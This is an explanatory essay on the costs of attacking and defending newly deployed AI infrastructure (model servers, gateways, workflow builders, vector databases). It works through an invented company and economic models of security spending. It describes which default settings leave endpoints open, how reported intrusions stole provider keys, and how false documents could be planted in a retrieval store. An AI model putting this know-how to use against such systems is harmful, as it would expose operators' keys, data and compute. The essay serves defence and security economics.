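# What it costs to attack and to defend AI infrastructure when organisations first deploy it

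## What organisations deploy first, and what counts as a cost

AI infrastructure is the servers and programs that run AI systems: the software that loads a model and answers requests, the databases it draws on, and the services that hold the passwords for everything else. Organisations install it much as they once installed web servers, often on rented machines and often through staff whose job is not security. People who work in security commonly claim that attacking such systems costs far less than defending them, and that the gap is widest during initial deployment. This period runs from a system's first installation until the organisation has added it to its inventory, assigned it an owner and brought it under routine security controls.

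Whether either claim is true depends a good deal on what the organisation has installed, and on which costs someone chooses to compare.

### One company's first deployment

Marlow Pumps, an invented example, has 300 employees, two software developers and a part-time IT contractor. Its managers want an assistant that answers staff questions from the firm's manuals and order history.

The developers start with a model server, the program that loads a model and answers requests to it. They rent a machine with a GPU (the kind of processor on which large models run) and install Ollama, a popular free model server. According to Ollama's documentation, its local interface requires no authentication. This does no harm at first, because Ollama by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. To let colleagues use it, one of the developers changes a single setting so that the whole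 office can connect. If the rented machine has a public address and no firewall, this change also makes the model server an exposed service, meaning one that anyone on the public internet can reach, whether or not it requires a password.

A stranger who finds an exposed model server can copy the model, give it instructions its owner never intended, or use the hardware for free. Elastic's *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*, a rule for detecting connections from outside the network, lists all three. Free use may be the main attraction. IT Brew quoted Didier Stevens, a volunteer incident handler at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who interpreted a flood of identical test questions as a search for open models to use, not necessarily to break.

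If Marlow had chosen vLLM, another model server, the developers could have set an optional key, a long password that programs send with each request. According to vLLM's *Security*, this key protects only network addresses that begin with /v1 or a few similar prefixes. Even without the key, a request to /invocations returns the same model output, a request to /pause stops the model for everyone, and a request to /update_weights can change how the model behaves. vLLM's developers recommend a firewall and a reverse proxy, a small server placed in front of vLLM that passes on only the requests its owner has listed.

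Staff soon ask for the stronger commercial models too, so Marlow adds an AI gateway, such as the widely used LiteLLM, to pass requests from the company's applications to several model providers. The gateway stores the keys for every provider the organisation uses, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*. Anyone who has a key can use it to run up charges. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024) reports an estimate by the security firm Sysdig that an attacker with stolen cloud credentials could cost the victim over $46,000 a day in model use. The figure is an estimate of possible losses, not a bill that a victim reported.

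Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway. The intruders probably entered through flaws in the exposed gateway. They then read the running program's settings, which can hold provider keys, the gateway's master key and the login for its database. They used that login to copy the tables of model settings and "virtual keys", which the gateway issues to its own users. They also prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency and left themselves a way back in.

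Marlow's sales team wants the assistant to draft quotations and file them. The developers install a workflow builder, a program in which staff chain together steps such as reading an email, querying the model and writing to the order system. The builder has to hold a key for each service in the chain and run code. In Langflow, one such builder, anyone who can reach a server with automatic login turned on can act as its administrator, according to Langflow's *API keys and authentication*. After an intrusion into Kestra, a similar product, Microsoft concluded that the intruders had probably bypassed the login and then defined a workflow that opened a command shell. They used the shell to collect passwords and keys that belonged to other programs on the same machine.

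The manuals go into a vector database, which stores passages of text alongside lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so that the assistant can find the passage closest to a question. Marlow runs its own copy of Qdrant. According to Qdrant's *Security & Access Control*, such copies have no authentication and listen on every network interface until the owner changes those settings. A stranger could read Marlow's documents, delete them, or add false ones for the assistant to quote. Some organisations install document handling and retrieval as one package, such as RAGFlow. In a RAGFlow break-in that Microsoft examined, the intruders had altered the program to send them each provider key that staff configured from then on.

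The last component is a connector, which lets the model query the order system and the file store. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to call outside tools. The connector needs accounts on the systems it queries. There is little evidence about this step. In a forecast that Voice&Data reported, TrendAI, Trend Micro's enterprise security business, described deployments in which connector tools ran under the same cloud identity as the gateway. In such a deployment, an intruder who can run code in the gateway can reach everything the connector can.

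### Why the start might be the most exposed period

Marlow's developers did nothing unusual, and people in security offer at least six explanations for why deployments like theirs start out exposed. These are all hypotheses, because a claim about new deployments in particular has to rest on a comparison with older ones, and experts' impressions don't provide that.

The most concrete explanation is that the software ships without a password. This is true of self-hosted Qdrant. Ollama has no password either, but it accepts no outside connections until someone enables them, and official Langflow packages now ship with automatic login turned off. The explanation therefore needs to be checked for each product and version, and a default setting doesn't show how many owners keep it.

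Pilots may also be missing from the inventory, and Marlow's contractor cannot patch a gateway that nobody told him about. Check Point Research, whose findings appear in TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*, warned that LiteLLM is embedded in many other platforms and internal tools, so a company may run it without having chosen it. A related worry is that no one with security duties owns the new system. The published support for this is mostly advice rather than measurements. TrendAI recommends that companies keep inventories of gateways and connectors and assign clear ownership, which suggests that its researchers think many do not.

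The concentration of many keys in one place is much better documented, at least as a feature of the software, and all three of Microsoft's cases involve it. But it does not readily explain why the danger would be greater at the start. A gateway holds at least as many keys in its third year as in its third week, and probably more, so concentration makes a break-in worse whatever the gateway's age.

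One problem that does come from being new is that a system has no record of normal behaviour. TrendAI advises companies to investigate unusual request volumes and abnormal spending, but in Marlow's first month nobody knows what levels are normal. Qdrant's audit log is off by default, so that component's record starts only when someone turns the log on. The missing record would affect how long an intruder stays unnoticed more than how easily one gets in.

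Organisations are also under pressure to launch. In IT Brew, Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute blamed "haphazard deployment" for open models, and Bob Rudis of the security company GreyNoise said people feel left behind if they are not doing something with AI. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont was harsher, describing organisations "obsessed with rushing out AI" in Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). These are informed opinions, but the incident that prompted Beaumont's does little to support his view. Criminals had published poisoned releases of LiteLLM, which were available for roughly 40 minutes, and stole secrets from automated build systems at companies that downloaded them. A careful company with a long-settled deployment could also have downloaded those releases.

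### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Suppose Marlow's model server is open, and an attacker is looking for such servers. All the figures here are invented. The attacker spends $1,000, tries 10,000 servers and gets into 100. Attacker's cost means everything spent on tools, computing, labour and risk. The same $1,000 works out to 10 cents per target or $10 per success. Each break-in earns the attacker $200 from resold access. If Marlow is hit, its breach loss (stolen computing, recovery work and lost business) is $50,000. Defender's cost is what an organisation spends to prevent, detect and repair breaches, excluding breach loss. Here, $500 pays for an afternoon's work on a password, a firewall and a proxy. An intruder would then need several days of skilled labour to get in.

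| Invented figures | Open server | After Marlow spends $500 | After Marlow spends another $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's cost per success | $10 | $5,000 | $5,250 |
| Attacker's earnings per dollar spent | $20 | $0.04 | just under $0.04 |
| Breach loss if the attack succeeds | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The attacker spends $10 and the breach costs Marlow $50,000, a ratio of one to 5,000. That ratio has almost no bearing on whether defence is expensive, because neither figure includes the cost of defence. The size of the loss does affect how much Marlow should be willing to pay to avoid it.

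Breaking into Marlow's server costs an attacker $10 while it is unlocked and $5,000 once it is locked, and locking it costs Marlow $500. Comparing the $10 with the $500 makes Marlow's position look worse than it is, because the attacker's cost is $10 only until Marlow spends the $500. The term "cost asymmetry" is useful only if it means a lasting difference between the two sides' costs for the same system, which excludes a gap that can be reversed in an afternoon.

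The last comparison is the effect of one more dollar spent by each side. Marlow's first $500 adds $4,990 to the attacker's cost, or about $10 for each dollar. Its next $500, perhaps for a monthly look at the logs, adds only $250, or 50 cents for each dollar. The attacker used to make $20 for each dollar spent and now makes 4 cents, so a sensible attacker goes elsewhere. The effect of one more dollar should guide a budget, but it is the hardest comparison to measure because it requires knowing what would have happened at a different level of spending.

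The example favours the defender, but different assumptions could easily shift the balance. The $500 figure applies only if someone knows the server exists. If Marlow first had to find every forgotten pilot, it might spend $20,000. Passwords and firewalls also need upkeep. And if each of the 9,900 owners whose servers withstood the attack had spent $500, together they would have spent nearly $5 million against one attacker who spent $1,000. That total might be the right figure for a government estimating what insecure defaults cost a country, but it is irrelevant to a single company deciding what to do this week.

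### Misconfiguration and vulnerability

Marlow's repair was cheap because its server was misconfigured. A misconfiguration is a setting, chosen or left at its default, that gives outsiders access although the software works as designed. A vulnerability is a flaw in the software itself, which its makers normally remove with a patch. vLLM has examples of both. An operator who puts it on a public address without setting a key has misconfigured it, and strangers can get in. Red Hat (2026) recorded a vulnerability that, from version 0.3.0 until 0.22.0, let callers bypass the key check and use the interface even where the operator had configured a key. Upgrading fixed this, but choosing a better key would not have.

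Misconfigurations take little effort to abuse because the attacker has nothing to discover. An ordinary request, like one a legitimate user would send, works on every copy left in the same state. They also take little effort to fix because the product already includes what the owner needs to secure it. Qdrant estimates that its tutorial on securing a self-hosted copy takes 45 minutes. With a vulnerability, someone has to find the flaw and work out how to use it, and the owner has to wait for a patch and then install it, perhaps at an inconvenient time.

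The line between a misconfiguration and a vulnerability can move. An older page of Langflow's documentation lists automatic login as an ordinary feature that is on by default. In July 2026, IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) classed that same default, in versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, as a vulnerability with a severity of 9.8 out of 10, because any visitor could obtain an administrator's token valid for 365 days. The remedy was to upgrade to version 1.10.1, which changed the default. But Langflow warns that if an old settings file explicitly turns automatic login on, it overrides the new default, so a company can install the new release and still be exposed. Anyone who counts misconfigurations and vulnerabilities separately has to decide which category that server belongs in.

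According to Langflow's upgrade instructions, the owner of a fresh installation can turn off automatic login with two lines in a settings file. On an established installation, the owner has to back up the database, set a password on the account that owns the existing workflows, change the settings and restart. An owner who skips the preparation can be locked out of that account. Even after all these steps, sessions and keys that the server issued earlier remain valid. This counts against the idea that defenders are worst off at the beginning. For this kind of fault, prevention may be easiest on the first day, provided somebody is there to do it.

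### What each kind of evidence can answer

No one type of study covers all three comparisons. Economic models give the conditions under which attack would be cheaper than defence, and how much a firm should spend when deployment begins, but observation is needed to check whether those conditions hold. Experiments that price an attack and a repair measure both costs in dollars, but only for the tasks the researchers picked. Honeypots are decoy servers set up to look like real services so that their owners can record attacks. They show how soon attackers arrive and what they try, but not what a real victim would have lost.

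Internet scans count exposed services and those that outsiders can get into. Researchers usually cannot tell from a scan whether a pilot is three weeks old or abandoned, or whether it belongs to a company or a hobbyist, which seriously limits the use of scans for claims about age. Incident reports describe what intruders did once inside, and occasionally what the attack cost, but they cover only attacks that someone noticed and chose to publish. Surveys record what firms believe about their own controls, budgets and losses. Statistical studies of many firms come closest to measuring the effect of one more dollar of security spending, because they can test whether firms that spend more suffer fewer breaches. That effect is hard to isolate, however, because firms often raise their spending after intruders have already got in.

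The source of the data also matters, because many of the scans, decoys and incident reports come from companies that sell protection against the problems they are counting.

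## Models of why attack can be cheaper than defence

Marlow Pumps now runs five AI components. An intruder needs a way into only one of them, while Marlow has to protect them all. Most claims that attack is cheaper than defence start from this contrast, which researchers have turned into several models. Some of these models strongly support the claim, but others give a different result, mainly because they also include the attacker's spending.

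### A bug hunt with unequal teams

Ross Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, illustrated the contrast with numbers. He imagined that a large product, Windows 2000, had 1,000,000 bugs, and that a tester would need 1,000,000,000 hours on average to find any particular one. A tester would therefore find a bug of some kind about once every 1,000 hours. Paddy, who wants to break into a British Army computer, has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year, so he finds one bug a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give him the equivalent of 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

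Anderson wrote that Brian would find 100,000 bugs in a year, with a 10% chance that Paddy's was among them, but his inputs give lower figures. Ten million hours at one bug per thousand hours comes to 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total. Brian would need 100 million hours to reach the printed figures. The correction strengthens the argument, because Brian does 10,000 times as much work as Paddy and still has only a 1% chance of finding Paddy's bug.

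Anderson considered three ways the attacker's advantage might shrink. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, so Paddy would need 100 helpers or have to trade discoveries with other attackers. His costs would rise but stay far below Brian's. Second, perhaps half of the dangerous bugs are of one type, and a new compiler could remove them all at once. Third, the makers could keep the part of the product that enforces security small enough that they can find every bug in it. Anderson thought this unlikely to happen soon, because it would make work harder for the outside developers whose applications make a platform worth buying.

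For Marlow, Anderson's calculation applies to vulnerabilities, which somebody has to discover, but not to misconfigurations such as Qdrant's missing password.

Even with vulnerabilities, Marlow differs from Brian because it will never search vLLM for bugs. vLLM's developers and outside researchers do that, and each patch they release serves every user, so Marlow pays only to install patches. Brian's hours are a cost to society as a whole, not to Marlow.

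### Paths and steps

*Core Collapse* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes guidance on cloud security, offers a model based on routes through a network rather than bugs. An attacker can choose any one of several paths but must get past every safeguard on that path, a structure the Alliance calls "OR-of-ANDs".

If b is the chance of getting past one safeguard, multiplying the b's along a path gives the chance of getting all the way through it. The chance that at least one path works is then:

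P = 1 − ∏ (1 − ∏ b)

The inner product runs over the safeguards on one path and the outer product runs over the paths. For n paths with k equally strong safeguards each, the formula simplifies to P = 1 − (1 − bᵏ)ⁿ. In the Alliance's example, an attacker gets past any one safeguard 10% of the time and past three in a row 0.1% of the time. With 100 such paths, the chance of a breach rises to 9.5%.

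Suppose five paths lead to Marlow's order records, one through each component, and each path has two safeguards. If an intruder gets past each safeguard 20% of the time, each path works 4% of the time, and the chance that at least one works is 18.5%. Adding a third safeguard of the same strength to every path cuts these chances to 0.8% and 3.9%.

| Invented figures: chance that at least one path works | Two safeguards on each path | Three safeguards on each path |
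|---|---|---|
| 5 paths | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| 10 paths | 33.5% | 7.7% |
| 20 paths | 55.8% | 14.8% |

On these numbers, adding one safeguard to every path helps the defender more than doubling the number of paths helps the attacker. Doubling the paths a little less than doubles the risk, while the extra safeguard removes roughly three quarters of it or more. But the defender has to pay for that safeguard on every path. At $500 each, this costs the defender $2,500 for five paths and $10,000 for twenty, and costs the attacker nothing. Some safeguards cover many paths for one price. The Alliance's examples include multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, and limits on what a machine may send out of the network.

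Overlooking a single path can greatly increase an attacker's total chance of success. If Marlow adds the third safeguard to four paths but overlooks the fifth, the total is 7.0% instead of 3.9%. If the overlooked path is a workflow builder that lets any visitor act as administrator and already has access to the order system, the total is 100%, whatever Marlow spent on the other four. The Alliance makes the same point with a company that guards its production database well but whose developers keep cloud passwords in their browsers. Phishing a developer works 4.5 times in 10,000. Attacking the database directly works once in ten billion tries (the Alliance printed one in a billion, but its three factors multiply to the smaller number), so spending more on the database would barely reduce the company's total risk.

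These sums also depend on safeguards failing independently, and in AI infrastructure they often won't. In the LiteLLM break-in that Microsoft investigated, the intruders found the database login in the gateway's settings, so getting past one safeguard also got them past the next. If Marlow's third safeguard opens with a password stored behind the second, the risk stays at 18.5% and Marlow has wasted the money it spent on the third. The Alliance acknowledges this problem and describes its probabilities as illustrative, based on practitioners' experience rather than measurement.

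A safeguard can also help even if intruders eventually get past it. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) describes a "delay" strategy, in which each defence only has to slow intruders down until the defenders discover and remove them. Defenders then don't need to close every path, but the strategy works only if somebody is watching and can recognise an intruder, which is hard in Marlow's first month.

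The OR-of-ANDs formula does not include prices. P is the risk from an attacker who is willing to try every path, and the formula does not explain why anyone would make that effort to attack a pump company.

### What a mass attacker has to earn

If one weak point were enough to get a person hacked, nearly everyone would be hacked all the time. People reuse passwords and ignore updates, and most of them come to no harm in a given year. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, tried to explain the gap. An attacker who goes after the whole internet does not study each person for a weak point. He picks one method, tries it on everybody, and needs the average result to pay. His expected profit is:

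U = (1 − s) × Σ pᵢGᵢ − C

Here pᵢ is the chance that the method works on target i, Gᵢ is what the attacker gains if it does, and C is the cost of the whole campaign. The term s is the chance that somebody else, such as a bank's fraud department, stops the attacker from collecting.

In an invented example, an attacker targeting AI gateways spends $1,000 on preparation and 1 cent on each of 300,000 hosts, for a total of $4,000. The method works on 0.1% of hosts, and each success brings in $50 from resold keys. The table shows how sensitive the result is to these figures.

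| Invented campaign against 300,000 hosts | Successes that pay | Earnings | Cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 300 | $15,000 | $4,000 | $11,000 profit |
| Success rate falls to 0.01% | 30 | $1,500 | $4,000 | $2,500 loss |
| Original success rate, but model providers cancel three in four stolen keys before the attacker can sell them | 75 | $3,750 | $4,000 | $250 loss |
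| Success rate of 0.01%, but each host costs 0.1 cent | 30 | $1,500 | $1,300 | $200 profit |

The attacker breaks even at 80 successes, or about one host in 3,750. When the success rate falls to 0.01%, 30 hosts are still vulnerable, but a rational attacker doesn't run the campaign, so other people's care protects those hosts too. Florêncio and Herley used the example of a dog's name as a password. It may open the occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the names are worth. Marlow can't control this protection or count on it. As the table's last row shows, a fall in the attacker's costs can remove it even if Marlow changes nothing.

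The two models therefore differ on how much the attacker's costs matter. The Cloud Security Alliance treats the cost of selecting a target as essentially zero. Herley, in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, argued that the whole cost of an attack is never zero and is the main limit on attackers. If an attack cost nothing, attackers would run it against everyone continuously, and spam would crowd out all other traffic. The difference between the models is smaller than it looks, because much of Herley's case concerns what happens after the break-in. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen bank password still has to recruit someone to receive the money and send it on by an irreversible method.

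This makes the $50 the most doubtful number in the invented campaign. Herley cited a market that paid $100 to $180 per thousand hijacked computers in developed countries, or at most 18 cents each. At 18 cents each, 300 successes would earn $54 against costs of $4,000. A stolen provider key or a machine with a good GPU is probably worth much more, because the thief can use it or sell access to it without going through a bank. Whether it is worth $50 has to be measured, and a few researchers have priced parts of such attacks.

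Attackers who choose their victims individually have a different problem, which is finding the ones worth attacking. Herley calculated that if one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and one attempt in 20 must be profitable, the attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times more common among the good targets than among the rest. Such signs are rare. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that attacks which need effort for each user will reach only a tiny fraction of users. Exposed AI infrastructure gives attackers an unusually good sign that a target is open, because a model server that answers a test question must be open. The answer doesn't show whether the owner has anything else worth stealing.

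Preparation costs matter most in attacks that exploit vulnerabilities. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, starts from the observation that writing a working exploit takes a large investment before the first victim. It predicts that such an attacker will be slow to take up new vulnerabilities, prefer easy ones, and use only one for each version of a program, because a second exploit would mostly work on machines that the first can already compromise. The researchers tested these predictions against a large record of mass attacks, drawn from two million attack signatures, and found that they held.

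Their result limits the claim that defenders have to close every gap, because mass attackers leave many gaps alone. That may become less true as exploits get cheaper to write. The blogger lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, summarises a 2025 model by Carlini and colleagues, in which an exploit is worth the profit from each victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. Suppose a little-known workflow builder has 30 vulnerable users worth $50 each. An exploit that costs $10,000 to write would lose money, but one that costs $500 would make a profit of $1,000. Carlini and colleagues expected large language models to lower costs in this way, so that niche software would no longer be protected by having few users. Cheaper exploits matter less for misconfigurations, which attackers can use without an exploit.

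### When both sides spend more

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. Its model of cyberattacks concerns zero-days, which are vulnerabilities known to an attacker but not to the software's makers or users.

Let N be the number of vulnerabilities in a system. The attacker's effort uncovers A of them and the defender's effort uncovers D, each at random. The expected number of zero-days that the attacker ends up with is:

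S = A × (N − D) / N

If there are N vulnerabilities, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, the attacker expects A × (N − D)/N zero-days, where (N − D)/N is the share the defender has missed. This formula holds as long as neither side's effort exceeds N. With 100 vulnerabilities and equal effort, the expected number of zero-days rises from 9 when each side finds 10 to 25 when each finds 50, then falls to 9 when each finds 90 and to zero when each finds all 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive.

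Attack can be cheaper than defence when the attacker and defender each search a small part of a large space for vulnerabilities, because they seldom look in the same place. Once the defender has searched nearly all of it, the attacker has little left to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall, where covering the whole border is much more than twice as good as covering half, because an attacker can walk around the half wall.

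The formula also shows why the "one way in" argument is hard to dismiss. When each side finds 95 of the 100 vulnerabilities, the attacker still expects nearly five zero-days, and when each finds 99, he expects about one. If he needs only one, he can expect to succeed with equal spending unless the defender finds nearly every vulnerability.

Under OD-scaling, even Marlow's first spending on security helps the defender. The rise from 9 to 25 comes entirely from the attacker's additional effort. If that effort stays at 20, the attacker can expect 20 zero-days when the defender has found no vulnerabilities, 10 when the defender has found 50 and none when the defender has found 100. Each vulnerability the defender finds reduces the expected number of zero-days by the same amount.

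In a new deployment, therefore, only the defender starts at the bottom of the curve. Marlow has covered nothing, but attackers already have scanners and published exploits that they built for other targets and can reuse. In the formula, D is zero, A is already positive, and the attacker keeps everything he finds. How far Marlow is from full coverage depends on N. For the faults Marlow controls, such as missing passwords, public network addresses and keys with too many rights, N might be a couple of dozen, and one competent person could work through the list. Nobody knows N for undiscovered flaws in the software.

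Garfinkel and Dafoe made three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, no new vulnerabilities appear during the contest, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort. If both sides use similar automated tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. The second assumption is a poor fit for a growing pilot, because each component Marlow adds brings its own faults and raises N. Defence also has to work completely at each point it covers, and a new password on an open server does so only until somebody leaks it.

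Zero-days also show how widely the cost of attacks varies. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, used four zero-days in Windows. That number alone doesn't establish whether the attackers or the defenders spent more. But an operation that uses four unknown flaws to reach one facility is very different from a script that tries the same request on 300,000 hosts, and a general claim that attack is cheap would have to be true of both.

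### Which assumptions fit the first months

None of these models has the age of a deployment as a variable, so the claim that the gap is widest at the start needs further assumptions. The Cloud Security Alliance comes closest to supplying them, with an equation for how exposure changes over time:

dV/dt = ν − αV

V is the number of faults an attacker could use, ν is the rate at which new ones appear, and α is the rate at which defenders remove them. If two faults appear each month and defenders remove them at a rate of half the existing faults per month, V settles at four. A deployment that begins with ten faults therefore gets safer as V falls towards four, while one that begins with a single fault gets more dangerous as V rises towards it.

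During initial deployment, however, nobody may be responsible for removing faults, which makes α zero. A pilot that begins with one fault and gains two a month has 13 after six months. On these assumptions, the system is safest on its first day and most at risk on the last day before someone takes it over. A product that ships unsecured would reverse this order. "The start" in the popular claim could mean either the day of installation or the whole period without an owner, and the equation gives very different answers for the two.

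Langflow's login is easier to secure on a fresh installation, and the same is probably true of a network's layout. The Alliance prefers to delete paths, mainly by splitting a network into zones with few connections between them. It also considers this the most expensive remedy, because companies have to redesign old applications that were built to reach everything and rebuild the way people sign in. No old applications depend on Marlow's assistant yet. Putting it in a separate zone in the first week should cost much less than moving it there two years later, when half the company relies on it.

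Anderson suggested that products might ship open even when customers aren't careless. In markets where the first popular product tends to win, a maker benefits from releasing early and fixing security later. Strict security also annoys the developers whose support the maker needs, so makers leave users to secure the product. He was writing about Windows, but makers of AI infrastructure also compete for developers, and Langflow's change of default in version 1.10.1 is at least consistent with his account. If he is right, early adopters bear some defence costs that later adopters avoid.

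The right model of the attacker depends mostly on who has deployed the system. A company like Marlow is unlikely to attract an attacker who will test every path, so the profit condition in Florêncio and Herley is a more realistic starting point, even though they wrote about consumers and left out attackers with motives other than money. A laboratory with valuable models or a large compute cluster has to take the OR-of-ANDs more literally. Groš (2021), a work in progress, accepted that attackers have the upper hand but pointed out that they too work under uncertainty. A stranger who finds Marlow's model server can't easily tell what lies behind it. The first $500 spent on security may be enough to send a mass attacker elsewhere. Whether Marlow should spend more depends on what it stands to lose, which is the starting point of the Gordon–Loeb model of security investment.

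## Models of how much to spend when deployment begins

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, model how much a firm that knows what it could lose should spend to protect a single set of information, such as a customer list. Their model can help a firm set a budget because it compares the defender's cost with the breach loss it avoids. It can't be used to determine whether attack is cheaper than defence because it leaves out the attacker's cost.

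### The 37% ceiling

In their notation v is the "vulnerability" of the information. The word here means a probability, the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and not a flaw in software. L is the loss from a breach, already multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks in the first place. The expected loss without further security is therefore vL. If the firm spends z, the chance that an attack succeeds falls to S(z, v), and the firm's net benefit is:

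[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

Gordon and Loeb assumed that each dollar spent on security lowers the probability of a breach, S, but by less than the dollar before it. So the firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces expected loss by one dollar.

Where that point lies depends on the shape of S, and they examined two families of functions. A simple member of one is v/(1 + az), and the other is v^(az+1), where a measures how well the money works. In both families, each dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it, or a smaller one. This property is enough to produce a ceiling. Suppose that at the best level of spending a share r of the original risk remains, so that the remaining expected loss is r × vL. The last dollar avoids one dollar of that, which is a fraction 1/(r × vL). Every earlier dollar removed at least the same fraction, so after z dollars:

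r ≤ e^(−z/(r × vL)), or, rearranged, z ≤ (−r ln r) × vL

The term −r ln r reaches its maximum of 1/e when r is 1/e, so the best spending is at most vL/e, roughly 37% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved this separately for their two families. Lelarge and Baryshnikov later generalised the rule, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016).

For an AI pilot at a company much larger than Marlow, with v = 0.2 and L = $5 million, the expected loss is $1 million and the ceiling is about $368,000. An easy mistake is to apply the 37% to the $5 million instead of the expected loss, which gives $1.84 million. If $5 million is the full damage from a breach and the chance of an attack is only 50%, L is $2.5 million and the ceiling falls to $184,000.

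The best amount to spend may also be far below the ceiling. The table uses the function v/(1 + az) and varies only how effective the spending is.

| Invented pilot with an expected loss of $1 million | Best spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Remaining expected loss | Spending plus remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dollar avoids $1 of loss | $0 | 20% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
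| First dollar avoids $4 of loss | $250,000 | 10% | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| First dollar avoids $100 of loss | $90,000 | 2% | $100,000 | $190,000 |

For this function, the best amount to spend never exceeds 25% of the expected loss. The firm whose first dollar avoids $100 of loss spends less than the one whose first dollar avoids $4, and ends up much safer. A low security budget in a survey can therefore mean either that a firm has neglected its pilot or that its problems were cheap to fix.

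Using the function v^(az+1), with L at $400,000 and one particular value of a, Gordon and Loeb found that a firm should spend nothing if v is below about 10% or above about 70%. They were thinking of secrets that leak through many people at once, such as a plan to sell a business unit. For Marlow's open model server, where v is 1, the function implies that no amount of spending helps, which is false because a password would protect it. Willemson made the same objection in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* and doubted that the function in its original form describes any real threat. The one piece of evidence for it came from Tanaka and Matsuura's study of email viruses at Japanese firms. Willemson considered this support remote because they had compared the function only with Gordon and Loeb's other family of functions.

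### Where the ceiling fails

Gordon and Loeb assumed that the firm already has some security in place, such as an IT officer who spends part of the week on it, so that a little more money always buys a little more protection. A new pilot often has no such person. If an attack on Marlow's open server is certain and the breach loss is $50,000, the ceiling on spending is $18,394. Marlow has to spend $20,000 finding its forgotten pilots before it can spend $500 locking the server, so the total exceeds the ceiling. The spending is still worthwhile if it prevents nearly all of the $50,000 loss.

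A fixed cost can also make it rational to spend nothing. The firm in the middle row of the table gains $250,000 from its security spending. If it first had to pay $300,000 to set up a team with no other use, it would do better to accept the risk. Gordon and Loeb acknowledged both effects. A company deploying its first AI system probably faces larger fixed costs than one deploying its tenth, so the 37% rule is least reliable for first-time deployers, who might want such a rule most.

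Hausken (2006), in *Returns to information security investment*, considered other shapes for S, including an S-shaped curve on which spending has very little effect at first, a large effect later and little effect again at the end. Willemson writes it as v/(1 + g(e^(hz) − 1)), where g and h set how slowly protection begins and how fast it then builds up. With g at 0.01 and h at 0.00001, the first $100,000 spent on the $1 million pilot avoids only $17,000 of expected loss, but the best budget is about $667,000, which brings spending plus remaining expected loss down to $780,000. A firm that tried $100,000, saw little benefit and stopped would have spent far more than it saved. Splitting a network into zones could work like this, because one overlooked connection may undo most of the benefit.

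Hausken's curve breaks Gordon and Loeb's assumption of falling returns, as he noted himself, so it doesn't refute their conjecture on its own terms. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), found a counterexample that does. He started from a function in which a finite sum b removes the risk completely:

S = v × (1 − z/b)^k for z below b, and 0 from there on

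Gordon and Loeb required that risk never quite reach zero. Willemson met that condition by replacing the part of the curve beyond the best level of spending with one that only approaches zero. Each dollar still avoids less loss than the one before, but it removes a growing percentage of the remaining loss, and the argument for the 37% ceiling no longer works. As k falls towards 2, the best level of spending can get arbitrarily close to 50% of the expected loss, or nearly $500,000 for the pilot.

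Willemson also dropped a condition on the curve's smoothness, which he thought unnecessary. This let k fall towards 1, which raised the ceiling towards 100%. But a firm whose optimal budget is that high gains very little by spending it. With k at 1.01, the pilot's owner would spend up to about $955,000 and finish with a total cost of $964,000, compared with $1 million if it did nothing.

If we assume nothing about the shape of S, we can conclude only that a firm should not spend more than its expected loss. Setting a tighter limit would require measuring S for the system in question, and Willemson found too little evidence to favour any particular function.

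### When waiting is cheaper

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm decides only once how much to spend. A real firm can postpone some of its spending until it knows more, and Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn argued that this "wait-and-see" approach can be rational. They drew on the idea of real options, which is that being able to delay an investment while uncertainty clears up has value.

Suppose a control for the pilot costs $300,000 and works completely. There is a 40% chance that attackers care about this kind of deployment. If they do, a firm without the control loses $200,000 in the first year, and it will lose another $800,000 in later years unless it buys the control. Never buying it has an expected cost of $400,000, and buying it on the first day costs $300,000. Waiting for an attack before buying has an expected cost of only $200,000, because there is a 40% chance that the firm pays $500,000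 for the breach and the control, and otherwise it pays nothing. A firm with no security spending in its first year might therefore have made a reasonable decision, but its budget would look the same if nobody had thought about it.

This result holds only if the first year's loss is below $450,000, the point at which the two choices cost the same. If that loss were $600,000 instead of $200,000, waiting would cost $360,000 on average and the firm should buy the control immediately. Irreversible damage also favours buying immediately, because no later purchase reduces it. A firm can cancel a stolen provider key within minutes of learning about the theft, but it cannot recall customer records that a stranger has copied. Waiting is therefore easier to justify for a model server that holds no company data than for a vector database that does.

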